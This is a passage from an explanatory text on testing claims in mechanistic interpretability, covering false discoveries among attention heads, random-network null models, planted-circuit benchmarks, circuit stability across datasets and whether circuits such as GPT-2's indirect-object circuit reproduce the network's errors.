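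Deborah Mayo, another philosopher of science, thinks use-novelty is the wrong criterion. She holds that a claim has passed a severe test only if it fits the data and would very probably have fitted them worse if it had been false. Testing on unused data does not guarantee this. For example, the probe trained on a random BERT predicted the sentiment of film reviews that were not used in its training. Those reviews were new in Worrall's sense, but the claim that BERT had learned to represent sentiment would have passed on a BERT that had learned nothing.

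Severity does not rule out reusing data either. A researcher who counts GPT-2's correct answers on a fixed list of sentences and reports 99.3% accuracy has built the claim from the data, but the claim is still secure as a statement about that list.

A frozen test should meet both Worrall's criterion and Mayo's. Worrall's is easier to apply, because good records show which data people used. Mayo's requires an estimate of how well a false claim would have scored, which null models can provide.

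### Seven false finds among 144 heads

Suppose a researcher checks each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads for an effect on some behaviour, using a statistical test with a 5% false-positive rate. A head with no average effect then has a 5% chance of seeming to have one because of which sentences were sampled. If none of the heads has any effect, the researcher should expect 144 × 0.05 = 7.2 false positives. If the tests are independent, the chance of getting none is less than one in a thousand.

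The researcher screens those seven or so heads again on fresh sentences. Each false positive has a 5% chance of surviving, so on average 7.2 × 0.05 = 0.36 of them remain, and there is still a 30% chance that at least one survives.

In a real search, some heads do matter. Suppose that ten of them do, and that each screen detects such a head 80% of the time:

| | Heads that matter | Heads that don't | Share of finds that are false |
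|---|---|---|---|
| Before screening | 10 | 134 | – |
| After the first screen | 8 | 6.7 | 46% |
| After the second screen | 6.4 | 0.3 | 5% |

The second screen removes nearly all the false finds, but it also loses one or two real heads. Another option is to run a single screen and require much stronger evidence. The Bonferroni correction does this by dividing the false-positive rate by the number of tests, which gives 0.035% per head here. This keeps the chance of any false find at 5% or less, but detecting a weak head then takes many more sentences.

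*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because it tested many small volumes of brain without correcting for the number of tests.

The figure of 0.36 holds only if the errors in the second screen are independent of those in the first. If the researcher reused the original sentences, all seven false finds would pass again. If the new sentences came from the old templates, a head that responds to a quirk of those templates could pass any number of screens.

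The survivors' scores are too high even after a good second screen. Suppose 20 candidate circuits all have a true faithfulness of 0.80, and each measurement has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.03. The highest of the 20 scores will be about 0.86 on average. The circuit with that score will average 0.80 when measured again on new data.

The researcher therefore needs three sets of data: discovery data for finding and revising candidates, selection data for choosing among them, and test data for scoring the chosen one. Machine learning researchers usually call the first two training and validation data.

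### What to write down

Before anyone runs the test, the researcher should record at least these things:

- The network and the full claim, including the order of its steps.
- The source of the test data, how many inputs there will be, and the rule for discarding any. Many studies discard inputs that the network gets wrong, which limits the claim to its successes.
- The intervention, including the replacement values and which altered sentence goes with which original. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, cite Miller and colleagues for the finding that a change of ablation can reverse the ranking of circuit-finding methods.
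- The score, down to the order of averaging and the rule for when two values count as equal.
- The null model, how many examples of it to generate, and which steps of the analysis to repeat on each one.
- The pass mark, and how many claims the researcher will test against it.

The pass mark should require a claim to beat the null model both by more than chance would explain and by enough to matter. With thousands of test sentences, a circuit could meet the first requirement with faithfulness only 0.01 higher than the null model's.

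A researcher can still choose a score that suits a favourite explanation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* acknowledges that its own proposals don't prevent this, but argues that if researchers report the choice, readers can treat it as an assumption rather than a finding.

### Published circuits against random ones

The indirect-object circuit recovers 87% of the network's performance, but that number is hard to judge without knowing what other circuits would score. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* supplies comparisons for six circuits. Two of them are Tracr networks, the one that computes the proportion of "x" characters and another that reverses a short sequence. The other four are the indirect-object circuit and three more that earlier researchers had found in trained networks:

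- a greater-than circuit in GPT-2 small, which completes "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year
- an induction circuit in a two-layer transformer
- a docstring circuit in a four-layer transformer, which predicts the next variable name in a description of a Python function.

The researchers first applied three strict tests. In the equivalence test, the circuit and the full network should each outscore the other on half of the inputs, give or take 10 percentage points. The independence test removes the circuit and checks whether the remaining network's scores are still related to the full network's. If the circuit is solely responsible for the network's performance on the task, the two sets of scores should be unrelated.

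The minimality test checks a circuit for unnecessary connections. The researchers added a random path to the circuit, removed one of the new connections and measured the effect. They repeated this at least 1,000 times per circuit to see how much a presumably useless connection matters. A circuit fails if at least one of its own connections matters no more than these added ones, after a Bonferroni correction.

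| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracr (both) | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Unclear |
| Indirect object | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The entry for the docstring circuit is unclear because the paper contradicts itself. Its main results list the circuit as minimal, but an appendix reports that fewer than half of the circuit's connections stand out from the random ones.

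The failures in the first column are less serious than they look. The indirect-object circuit outscored the network on 24% of sentences, and the other three did so on 3% to 10%. But the test counts only which scores higher, so a circuit that always scored below the network by a negligible amount would fail, while one with large errors in both directions could pass. The failures on minimality matter more in practice, because the researchers could remove about 20% of the connections in the indirect-object circuit, and about half of those in the greater-than circuit, with little loss of faithfulness.

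The passes on independence also need care, because both that test and the equivalence test pass a circuit unless the data show a flaw. A small dataset therefore makes passing easier. The researchers acknowledge that they did not study how often a flawed circuit would pass. A frozen test is safer if the claim fails unless the data show that any flaw is smaller than a stated size.

They then compared the four circuits from trained networks with random circuits, which they built by joining random paths from input to output. The published circuits did well on this test. The indirect-object and greater-than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the network's connections. The induction and docstring circuits beat random circuits containing 30% of the connections.

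These results show that not just any set of connections would do, but a random circuit is easy to beat because it can fail badly if it lacks one essential connection, even if it contains most of the others. In another example, *MechRL*, Khadka (2026) trained a program to find circuits for twelve behaviours in GPT-2 small, froze it, and applied it to seven behaviours that were not in its training. Its circuits had a faithfulness of 0.997 for choosing "he" or "she" and 0.826 for a simple syllogism. Random sets of connections of the same size scored 0.00 on all seven behaviours.

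Random circuits also have a disadvantage that has nothing to do with mechanism, since nobody searched for them. Each of Khadka's circuits was the most faithful of several attempts. As with the shuffled fly connectome, a fair comparison gives the null model the same chances as the real thing, which here means running the whole search on a network that lacks the mechanism. (Khadka froze the search procedure, not the circuits. Each circuit is still a new claim, found on the sentences that supply its score.)

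Removing a circuit is a poor test by itself, because a large drop in performance doesn't show that the circuit contains the whole mechanism. For the indirect-object and greater-than tasks, patching only the circuit's connections with their values on an altered input reduced performance more than patching every connection in the network. This didn't happen with zero ablation.

### Trained networks against untrained ones

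An untrained network with the same architecture is a stronger null model, because researchers can run their complete analysis on it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes this as the basic remedy for false discoveries. The researcher generates *B* networks with random weights, repeats the analysis on each one, including any training of probes, and counts the number *k* that score at least as high as the real network. The *p*-value is then

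*p* = (1 + *k*) / (*B* + 1).

If the claim is no more true of the real network than of the random ones, *p* falls below 0.05 at most 5% of the time. With 100 random networks, none of which matches the real network's score, *p* is 1/101, about 0.01. Twenty random networks are enough to get *p* just below 0.05.

The paper applies the test to three probing experiments. In the first, probes used BERT's activations to predict whether each of 1,000 film-review sentences was favourable. Probes on every layer of the trained network did much better than guessing, but at no layer were their results statistically distinguishable from those for 100 random versions of BERT, although the later layers showed a rising trend. In the second, probes identified parts of speech, and only those on the middle layers did better than probes on the random networks.

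The other layers may hold the same information, because much of it, like the sentiment of a review, is already in the words. Comparing the network with random networks isolates what training added, whereas comparing it with guessing also counts what was already in the input.

The third experiment shows why the choice of null model matters. Probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations that their names produced in Pythia-160m, a small language model. This time the null networks kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each token before the first layer, and had random weights only in the layers above. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in location. After the random layers, this fell to about 38%. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and by the end of the network the difference was about 25 standard deviations.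 Training those layers did add something, but most of the information about location was already in the embeddings. If the null networks had also had random embeddings, all of that information would have seemed to come from the later layers.

Sparse autoencoders have the same problem on a larger scale. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They also made three random versions of each model. In the first, they replaced every weight matrix with random numbers of the same mean and variance. In the second, they did the same but kept the trained embeddings. The third was the model before its first training step. As a control, they replaced each token's embedding in the trained model with fresh random noise, so the same token had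 a different vector each time it appeared.

Heap and colleagues scored 100 features from each autoencoder with a common automated method. A language model reads examples of text that activate a feature and writes an explanation. It then receives new examples with some tokens marked and uses the explanation to judge whether the marks are in the right places.

In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the noise control scored close to chance. But in the smallest models, the random versions scored lower than the trained ones. Several other standard measures, such as how well the autoencoder reconstructs the activations, were also similar for trained and random networks.

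The explanations may all have been accurate. A random network still turns the same token into similar activations each time, so an autoencoder can find a feature that responds to the word "river", and the explanation "the word river" will score highly. Heap and colleagues checked this by measuring how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. In the random networks, features tended to respond to one or a few tokens at every layer, while in the trained networks they covered more tokens in later layers. This difference doesn't show up in the explanation scores, though Heap and colleagues describe the measure as preliminary.

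They argue that if a random network would earn the same score, the score can't be a reason to believe that a feature reflects something the trained network learned. They don't claim that sparse autoencoders find nothing of interest in trained networks.

Beating a null model rules out chance but not rival explanations, which *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats as the deeper problem. Its example is a network with two redundant routes, the kind of case the completeness criterion was meant to detect. Units A and B each copy the same input, which is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. A circuit with only A and a circuit with only B are equally faithful and small, so researchers can't choose between them by using a null model or by preferring the simpler circuit.

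Setting B to 1 when the input is 0 rules out the circuit that lacks B, because the network then outputs 1 and the circuit predicts 0. Setting A to 1 instead rules out the other circuit. When no one knows which intervention would distinguish the competing explanations, the paper recommends reporting all those that fit, not only the one the method returned.

### Planted circuits

Running a method on null models gives its false positive rate, and running it on planted circuits gives its false negative rate. Tracr's compiled circuits passed all three strict tests in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, so the standards are achievable. However, a compiled network has no redundant components such as backup heads, and its weights look nothing like those produced by ordinary training.

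InterpBench, which Rohan Gupta and colleagues released in 2024, is a collection of small transformers trained by gradient descent, the usual method. During training, the researchers repeatedly swap activations between inputs. They reward the network when chosen parts behave like the steps of a known program and penalise it when other parts affect the answer. The resulting weights are more natural, but the training still discourages the redundancy that makes real networks hard to explain.

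Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) included both a network with a planted circuit and naturally trained networks in the same comparison in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. They trained the first in the style of InterpBench to perform the indirect-object task through a known circuit. The others were four ordinary language models, from GPT-2 small to the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The benchmark has four tasks: the indirect object, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions. They chose the last two because hardly anyone had studied them mechanistically, and researchers who keep studying the same tasks may make progress only on those.

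Each task has training data for finding circuits, validation data for tuning the method, a public test set, and a private test set that only the organisers can run. For the indirect object task, the private set contains names and objects that do not appear in the public data. This protects against circuits that depend on particular words, but a team that submits many times and keeps its best result is still selecting on the private set. Some of the sets are also small. The simple multiple-choice task has 50 private questions, so a success rate of 80% has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points.

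Nobody knows the true circuits in the ordinary networks, so Mueller and colleagues score how faithful a method's circuits are at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the network's connections to all of them. They plot faithfulness against size and measure the area between the curve and the ideal value of 1. A perfect method would score 0, and random selection scores about 0.7. This avoids choosing a size threshold, but it evaluates a method across many circuits and gives no pass mark for any one of them.

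The best methods on average were versions of attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of patching each connection instead of patching them one by one. A version called integrated gradients improves the estimate by averaging gradients over several steps between the original and the altered input. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, it scored 0.03, against 0.75 for random selection.

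A second part of the benchmark tests whether a method can find where a network stores a particular step of an algorithm. Learned alignments generally did best, and sparse autoencoder features did no better than raw activations. The proposed algorithm was sometimes in doubt. For two-digit addition, the benchmark assumes that the network computes whether to carry a one, but in the best layer found in Llama 3.1, swapping that step produced the predicted answer only 65% of the time.

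Three other teams have since competed on the private data with eight circuit-finding methods. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* that the best methods matched or slightly beat the earlier results. One team averaged the scores of several methods. Another resampled the training data and discarded connections whose effect was positive in some samples and negative in others, which resembles the second screen of the 144 heads. The third team's method scored 0.02 on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small but 0.57 in Qwen-2.5, another small language model, so a good result on one network did not carry over to the other.

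Success on the planted circuit also does not predict success on natural networks very well. The planted score in this table is the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen connection from the true circuit above one from outside it, so random ranking would score 0.5. All three columns are for the indirect-object task.

| Method | Planted circuit (higher is better) | GPT-2 small (lower is better) | Qwen-2.5 (lower is better) |
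|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Patching each connection separately | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Attribution patching, altered inputs | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Attribution patching, averages | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| Integrated gradients on activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Learned mask | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Similarity of activations, no intervention | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 |

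Mueller and colleagues tested ten methods on the network with the planted circuit and on GPT-2 small, and the correlation between the two rankings was about zero. Patching each connection separately was the worst method on the planted circuit and the best on GPT-2 small. Excluding that method raises the correlation to about 0.35.

Several things could explain this, and not all of them count against planted circuits. Mueller and colleagues used fewer examples for separate patching because it is slow, which may explain its odd results. Circuits found with averages are at a disadvantage on the natural networks, where the scoring replaces activations with those from altered inputs. The columns also measure different things, since a circuit can reproduce the behaviour well without containing the planted connections. Finally, there was only one planted network, so the ranking of methods on it might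 not hold for others.

Still, the similarity method matched a version of integrated gradients on the planted circuit, where both scored 0.71. On GPT-2 small it was far worse, at 0.42 against 0.03 for integrated gradients. Anyone choosing between them on the planted circuit alone could as easily have picked the wrong one. A planted circuit can catch gross failures, such as a method that ranks true connections below irrelevant ones, but choosing among the methods that pass requires selection data from the kind of network the claim is about.

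## Testing one claim on many datasets and stimuli

A researcher can hold back test data, fix a pass mark and run a good null model, and still test a claim on only one kind of input. If the claim holds only because of peculiarities in those inputs, it will keep passing until someone tests it on inputs from a different source.

### One neuron, three meanings

A common way to guess what a neuron represents is to find the inputs that activate it most and look for what they share. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) applied this method to neurons in BERT's last layer, using 624,712 sentences from four sources: Quora questions, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels.

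The Quora sentences that most activated neuron 221 were questions about what a song means. In the question-answering dataset, the top sentences began with a date and reported an event, such as a pilot ramming a bomber in 1940. In the novels, the top sentences described someone handling an object, such as taking a walkie-talkie out of a coat. Someone who had seen only the Quora sentences could have labelled the neuron "questions about songs", and more sentences from Quora would probably have confirmed that label.

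To find out how common this is, pairs of annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing how the researchers had chosen each set. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets that most activated a neuron and in 14% of randomly chosen sets. However, they also found one in 82% of the sets that scored highest along a random direction in BERT's activations. So the patterns are real, but finding one doesn't show that a neuron has a special meaning. On average, each neuron had 2.5 different patterns across the four sources.

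Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute most of the problem to how BERT arranges sentences in its activation space. Sentences from the same source lie together, and within each source's region, sentences on similar topics lie close together. The ten sentences furthest along any direction are often neighbours, so they tend to share a topic. In another source's region, the furthest sentences are a different group of neighbours with a different topic.

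Some directions kept their meaning across sources. The team checked whether a token became steadily more or less frequent as a neuron's activation rose. Within a single source, this held for 23% to 30% of neuron-token pairs. It held in all four sources for only 1.9% of pairs, but chance alone would produce almost none. Many of these tokens were common words such as "can" and "is". Someone looking only at the top ten sentences would probably have missed these relationships, because sentences have many other things in common.

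### A stimulus battery for curve detectors

Neuroscientists who study vision want to explain how neurons respond to natural scenes. But they generally test neurons with simpler stimuli, often because they can vary these smoothly (Wang and Ponce, 2022, *Tuning Landscapes of the Ventral Stream*). They then plot a neuron's response against one property of the stimulus, such as the angle of a line, to get a tuning curve.

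Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020), in *Curve Detectors*, applied this approach to InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. They claimed that ten neurons in one of its layers detect curves, each with its own preferred orientation, and they divided the claim into four parts:

- The neurons respond to curves, and not to something that often accompanies curves.
- They respond to curves of many sizes, colours and textures.
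- They have no other meaningful function.
- Together they cover all orientations.

Natural photographs provide a direct test of the third part. Nick Cammarata sorted more than 800 images into curves, imperfect curves, unrelated images and curves facing another way, without seeing how strongly each image activated the neuron under study. The strongest activations came almost entirely from curves, but weak activations are far more common, and many came from images he had labelled as unrelated. When the team weighted each image by its activation, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the total.

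They attribute the other 45% to labelling mistakes and noise. As evidence, they traced which parts of an image had excited the neuron and often found faint curves that Cammarata had missed. But they looked for these curves after seeing that the neuron had responded, so this is weaker evidence than a second round of blind labelling would have been.

Photographs also contain misleading coincidences. Many of the images that activated this neuron most strongly showed clocks, so someone looking only at photographs could mistake it for a clock detector. Cammarata and colleagues therefore drew their own curves and varied the orientation and radius independently. These simple drawings contained no clocks, yet they raised the activation to up to 24 standard deviations above its average. Changing the colour or filling in the shape made little difference.

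To test the fourth part of the claim, they rotated natural images and plotted the responses of all ten neurons. Each neuron's response peaked around a preferred orientation, and as one neuron's response faded, another's grew. But with synthetic curves, they found two large gaps in the orientations covered. They attribute the gaps partly to other neurons, outside the ten, that respond to curves in two orientations. This explanation may be right, but it changes which neurons the claim is about.

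The neurons also responded weakly to straight edges, so they might have been detecting any shape with the right orientation. The team tested this by drawing angles, each made of two straight lines. An angle excited a neuron when one of its lines matched the direction of the neuron's preferred curve, and excited it most when the whole angle resembled that curve. The team then rounded the corner in stages, and the strongest response rose at every stage. Rounding should have made little difference if only orientation mattered.

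The drawings also revealed a weakness: barely visible changes in orientation or radius sometimes shifted the activation by several standard deviations. A tuning curve measured at widely spaced angles would not show these shifts.

Other neurons can be tested in the same way, by separating properties that usually occur together. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* describes neurons that respond where a finely detailed area meets a smooth one. This often happens at the edge of an object, but the neurons also respond to a change in detail where there is no edge, so they aren't specifically detecting object edges.

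Cammarata and colleagues designed their stimuli during months of exploring these neurons, so they did not run a frozen test. But the drawings have known angles and radii, so other researchers can reuse them without any labelling. *Curve Circuits* (2021) reuses them to compare the neurons with hand-written ones.

### Five kinds of input for a language circuit

Sentences have no equivalent of radius that a researcher can turn up smoothly. But a researcher can change one property of a sentence at a time and work out in advance what the claim implies. For the indirect-object circuit, the tests could look like this:

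| Kind of input | Example | What the claim predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase or new template | "Mary sat beside John on the train, and later John offered a sandwich to" | The same heads do the same jobs |
| Altered structure | "When Mary and John reached the park, Mary sat down. John threw a ball to" | Both names occur twice, so no name is left to output |
| Matched negative | "When Mary and John went to the store, he gave a drink to" | No name is repeated, so the heads that detect repetition should have little effect |
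| Rare or worst case | The sentence on which circuit and network differ most | The difference stays within a stated limit |
| Network error | A sentence after which GPT-2 small ranks "John" above "Mary" | The circuit also ranks "John" above "Mary" |

A claim could easily pass some of these tests and fail others, so each kind of input needs its own pass mark.

### New sentences and new circuits

Researchers can test the claim by running the original circuit on new sentences. They can also repeat the whole search on those sentences and check whether it returns the same circuit, which shows how much the claim depended on the original sample.

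In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) repeated the search for circuits, using attribution patching with integrated gradients. They studied indirect object identification, the greater-than task and subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small and two versions of the one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. To compare two circuits, they divided the number of connections found in both by the number found in at least one. This ratio, the Jaccard index, is 1 for identical circuits and 0 for circuits with no connections in common.

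| New data for the search | Average Jaccard index | Answers that differ from the network's |
|---|---|---|
| Resampled from the original inputs | 0.56 | 44% |
| Newly generated inputs | 0.79 | 30% |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.80 | 15% |

Two circuits with 100 connections each would have an index of 0.56 if they shared about 72.

Resampling the original inputs changed the circuits more than rewriting the prompts did, which seems odd. Méloux and colleagues drew inputs at random with replacement, so some appeared several times and, in a large dataset, about 37% did not appear at all. They conclude that the choice of connections is sensitive to the sample, while the general mechanism is somewhat more stable when the wording changes. The comparison is slightly uneven because they did not paraphrase the subject-verb prompts.

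Part of the instability comes from the network itself. When Méloux and colleagues measured the effect of each connection in GPT-2 small exactly, without the gradient approximation, it still varied a lot between inputs, with a standard deviation often close to half the average effect. A circuit either includes or excludes each connection, so small changes in the average effects can add or remove many connections near the threshold. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average index is above 0.8 over at least 100 resamples. They also note that their index counts all connections equally, so it could be low even if the most important connections are stable.

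In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) try to keep only the core of a circuit. Their method deletes each discovery example with a fixed probability, runs the search on what remains, and repeats this 1,000 times. It keeps a part if the search selects it in more than a set share of the runs, after allowing for sampling error. It leaves out parts that the search consistently rejects and parts for which the runs give mixed results.

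This procedure comes with a mathematical guarantee. If *p* is the probability of deleting an example and *τ* is the required share of runs, then with 99.9% confidence the decision about a part stays the same after any *r* insertions, deletions or replacements in the discovery data, where

*r* = log(1.5 − *τ*) / log *p*, rounded down.

For images, Anani and colleagues mostly use *p* = 0.6 and *τ* = 0.95, which gives *r* = 1, so the guarantee covers a change to only one example. They reach *r* = 59 with other settings, but at the same *τ* this means deleting 99% of the examples in each run. The guarantee also concerns only which parts the method selects, so it would hold equally well for a method that consistently selected the wrong ones.

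Whether these circuits work on unfamiliar inputs has to be tested separately. For a harder version of the indirect-object task, Anani and colleagues found circuits on one set of prompts and tested them on another. The certified circuit got 91% right, the ordinary circuit 85%, and the full network 79%. The 91% is probably somewhat too high, because for the language tasks they tuned *p* and *τ* separately and reported the best settings, with each circuit at its best size. More importantly, a circuit that beats the network by 12 points must disagree with it on at least 12% of prompts. It describes the network's behavior on those prompts poorly, though it may be useful for some purposes.

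### Sentences that break the algorithm

If both names occur twice, the three-step algorithm has no name left to output. Wang and colleagues confirmed that GPT-2 small does worse on such sentences, but they didn't predict how much worse.

Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, measured the network and the circuit on 200 sentences of each kind. The giver's name occurs twice in every sentence, while the right name occurs twice in one variant and three times in the other.

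| Occurrences of the right name | Network's logit difference | Original circuit's logit difference | Circuit as a share of network |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
| Two | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
| Three | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

If we count only the two names, a logit difference of 2.12 gives the correct name a probability of about 89%. So the network does worse on these sentences, but still much better than it could by following the algorithm. With a pass mark such as "a logit difference close to zero", this result would have counted as a failure for the claim, even though it looked like a success.

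The circuit's high score is even stranger because the circuit is supposed to carry out the algorithm that fails here. Nainani and colleagues traced the score to the ablation. The circuit includes the heads that detect repetition, but only at the second occurrence of the giver's name. Everywhere else, the ablation replaces their outputs with averages. When the correct name is also repeated, the ablation erases the signal about that repetition but keeps the signal about the giver's. The only name left for the circuit to suppress is the giver's, which is the wrong answer. In the full network, both signals remain, and some heads divide their attention between the two repeated names.

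They then looked for circuits for the new sentences. Path patching found the same 26 heads and no others. The circuit needed ten more connections for the sentences with two occurrences and twenty more for those with three, mostly so that the heads that detect repetition could also respond to the right name. With these connections, the circuits' logit differences were 77% and 79% of the network's.

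Nainani and colleagues conclude that the circuit generalises surprisingly well. This is fair for the location claim, at least for the heads, because the search could have found different ones. The new connections have weaker support, since the team chose them by checking which additions brought the circuit closest to the network on these sentences. The results fit the algorithm claim poorly. Both the network and the new circuit do better when the right name comes first in the sentence, and one of the previous token heads attends mostly to whichever name came first, but name order plays no part in the three-step algorithm.

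### When the mechanism should stay idle

Testing a mechanism only on inputs that need it cannot show that it is specific to those inputs. Anani and colleagues search for a separate circuit for each image class, such as crocodiles, and measure how often it classifies pictures of that class correctly. On one collection of difficult photographs, the certified circuits scored 94% and the full network scored 7%. But the test for the crocodile circuit contains only crocodiles, so a circuit that answered "crocodile" to every picture would score 100%. Adding pictures of lizards and logs would show whether the circuit can distinguish them from crocodiles.

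*When Circuits Are Too Broad* (2026) proposes "mechanistic unit tests", named after the small checks programmers run on each part of a program. A claimed mechanism should keep working when someone rewrites the input in ways that don't matter. It should stop working on matched negatives, which look similar but lack the property in question. Intervening on it should do little damage to other behaviour and work better than simple alternatives that change the same number of parts. Because a stronger intervention usually increases both the intended effect and the unintended damage, the paper proposes plotting one against the other at several strengths.

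The evidence for these tests is still limited to a controlled case study and a small pilot on distilgpt2, a reduced version of GPT-2, in which measuring only the intended effect could hide failures involving particular words and negation. But the tests follow the same logic as the fly screen, where most cell types did not move the rostrum and the model could have been wrong about any of them.

Good negatives for the indirect-object circuit should be new kinds of sentences that repeat no name. Sentences with three different names repeat none, but Wang and colleagues already used them to calculate the averages for their ablations. Replacing the giver's second mention with "he" also removes the repetition. If ablating the duplicate token heads on these sentences changed the network's choice of name as much as it does when the name is repeated, the heads' role would need another explanation.

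Another way to test a claim is to search for inputs on which it fails. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024) compares the full output probabilities of circuits and networks under resample ablation, and examines the inputs where they differ most. The indirect-object and docstring circuits failed to behave like their networks even on ordinary inputs from the original tasks.

The worst result among 100,000 sentences will usually be worse than the worst among 100, so a frozen test should specify the number of sentences as well as the acceptable difference. A single sentence that exceeds that difference refutes a claim about every sentence, but not a claim about the average.

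### Answers the network gets wrong

Zhang and colleagues asked whether circuits make the same mistakes as the networks they are meant to explain. They generated 100,000 indirect-object sentences, and GPT-2 small chose the wrong name in 884 of them. A circuit that reproduced none of these errors could still agree with the network on more than 99% of the sentences. They therefore scored circuits separately on the network's errors and its correct answers, using all 884 errors and a sample of 10,000 correct answers.

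The tests covered Wang and colleagues' circuit and three kinds of circuit found automatically, by ACDC, EAP-IG and Edge Pruning. ACDC goes through the connections one by one and removes each one whose removal barely changes the network's output. EAP-IG is attribution patching with integrated gradients, and Edge Pruning learns a mask over the connections. The figures in this table are for mean ablation.

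| Circuit | Agreement on correct answers | Agreement on errors | Correct answers, matched | Errors, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 99.5% | 15.2% | 94.9% | 14.8% |
| ACDC | 97.3% | 11.8% | 91.1% | 11.3% |
| EAP-IG | 99.1% | 41.7% | 81.9% | 42.4% |
| Edge Pruning | 98.3% | 11.4% | 93.0% | 11.1% |

With only two names to choose from, a coin toss would reproduce half of the network's errors. All four circuits reproduced fewer. When the network was wrong, they usually gave the right answer, which suggests that they lack something that pushes the network towards the wrong name. All three automatic searches were designed to match the network's full output, including its errors, so the methods did not cause this pattern by rewarding right answers.

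The last two columns control for the size of the gap between the two names' logits. The network may make most of its errors when the logits are nearly equal, and a small inaccuracy in the circuit could then change its answer. Zhang and colleagues therefore looked for a correct answer to pair with each error, with a logit gap of the same size to within 0.1. They found one for 805 of the 884 errors. For Wang and colleagues' circuit, the difference in agreement shrank only from 84 to 80 percentage points. For EAP-IG it shrank from 57 to 40, so nearly equal logits explain a fair part of that circuit's difference.

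On other tasks, matching sometimes removed the difference. A Llama 3.1 circuit for difficult school science questions agreed with the network on 80% of its correct answers and 55% of its errors, but on only 47% of the correct answers chosen by margins as small as those of the errors. Matching also has limits. For subtraction, only 20 of 56 errors could be paired with a correct answer. A circuit whose only fault is favouring the right name slightly too much would still do well on the matched correct answers and badly on the matched errors, so matching alone cannot show that a circuit lacks a particular computation.

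Agreement on errors is not always poor. For the docstring task, one EAP-IG circuit reproduced 69% of the network's errors and 66% of its correct answers. Giving errors more weight during the search improved agreement on errors for the indirect-object task. In one experiment with ACDC, it rose from 9% to 37%, but agreement on correct answers fell from 99% to 91%.

Zhang and colleagues then looked for what Wang and colleagues' circuit was missing. They considered 3,574 possible additions, each a head at a particular position in the sentence. They searched on 42,584 sentences, used another 17,416 to choose among the results, and ended up with 63 additions. They then froze the extended circuit and tested it on 26,000 further sentences, including 225 errors.

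| Circuit | Agreement on errors | Agreement on correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 14.2% | 99.3% |
| Original with a bias towards the giver's name | 20.4% | 98.9% |
| Original with random additions | 17.3–41.3% | – |
| Original with the 63 chosen additions | 75.1% | 98.9% |

The bias control tests a possibility that margin matching did not rule out, that the original circuit simply favoured the right name too much. If so, adding a constant to the other name's logit should have fixed the problem, but this recovered few errors. Random additions of a similar structure helped more, presumably because any addition brings the circuit closer to the full network, but even the best did much worse than the chosen set.

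The extension reproduced 137 more errors but 106 fewer correct answers, so overall agreement rose by only about 0.1 percentage points. A single score for all sentences would have hidden nearly all of this change. On another 5,200 new sentences, agreement on correct answers fell by 0.85 points, more than the 0.5 points the team had allowed when choosing the extension. The test used the familiar indirect-object templates, so it provides little evidence about other wording.

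Zhang and colleagues patched activations between the two circuits and found that the object in the sentence affects many of these errors. When they replaced information about a bone being given with information from a sentence about a snack, the extended circuit switched to the right name for 107 of the 137 recovered errors. In 68 of these 107 cases, the switch disappeared if they held the S-inhibition heads at their earlier values. The object therefore influences which name those heads suppress, although the three-step algorithm doesn't include it. The researchers don't know which property of the object matters, and they traced this effect only in errors that their extension had already recovered.

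### What a failure means

When a claim fails on new data, the researcher should first check that the test still makes sense. The indirect-object circuit scored too high on Nainani and colleagues' sentences because the ablation removed a signal that was absent from the original sentences. Averages calculated for one template may also be unsuitable for another.

If the test is sound, the claim may be false. "Neuron 221 detects questions about songs" is false as a general statement about BERT. It could still be true within a narrower scope, since among Quora questions the neuron responds most to questions about songs. Or the claim may correctly describe one mechanism while the network uses another for the new inputs.

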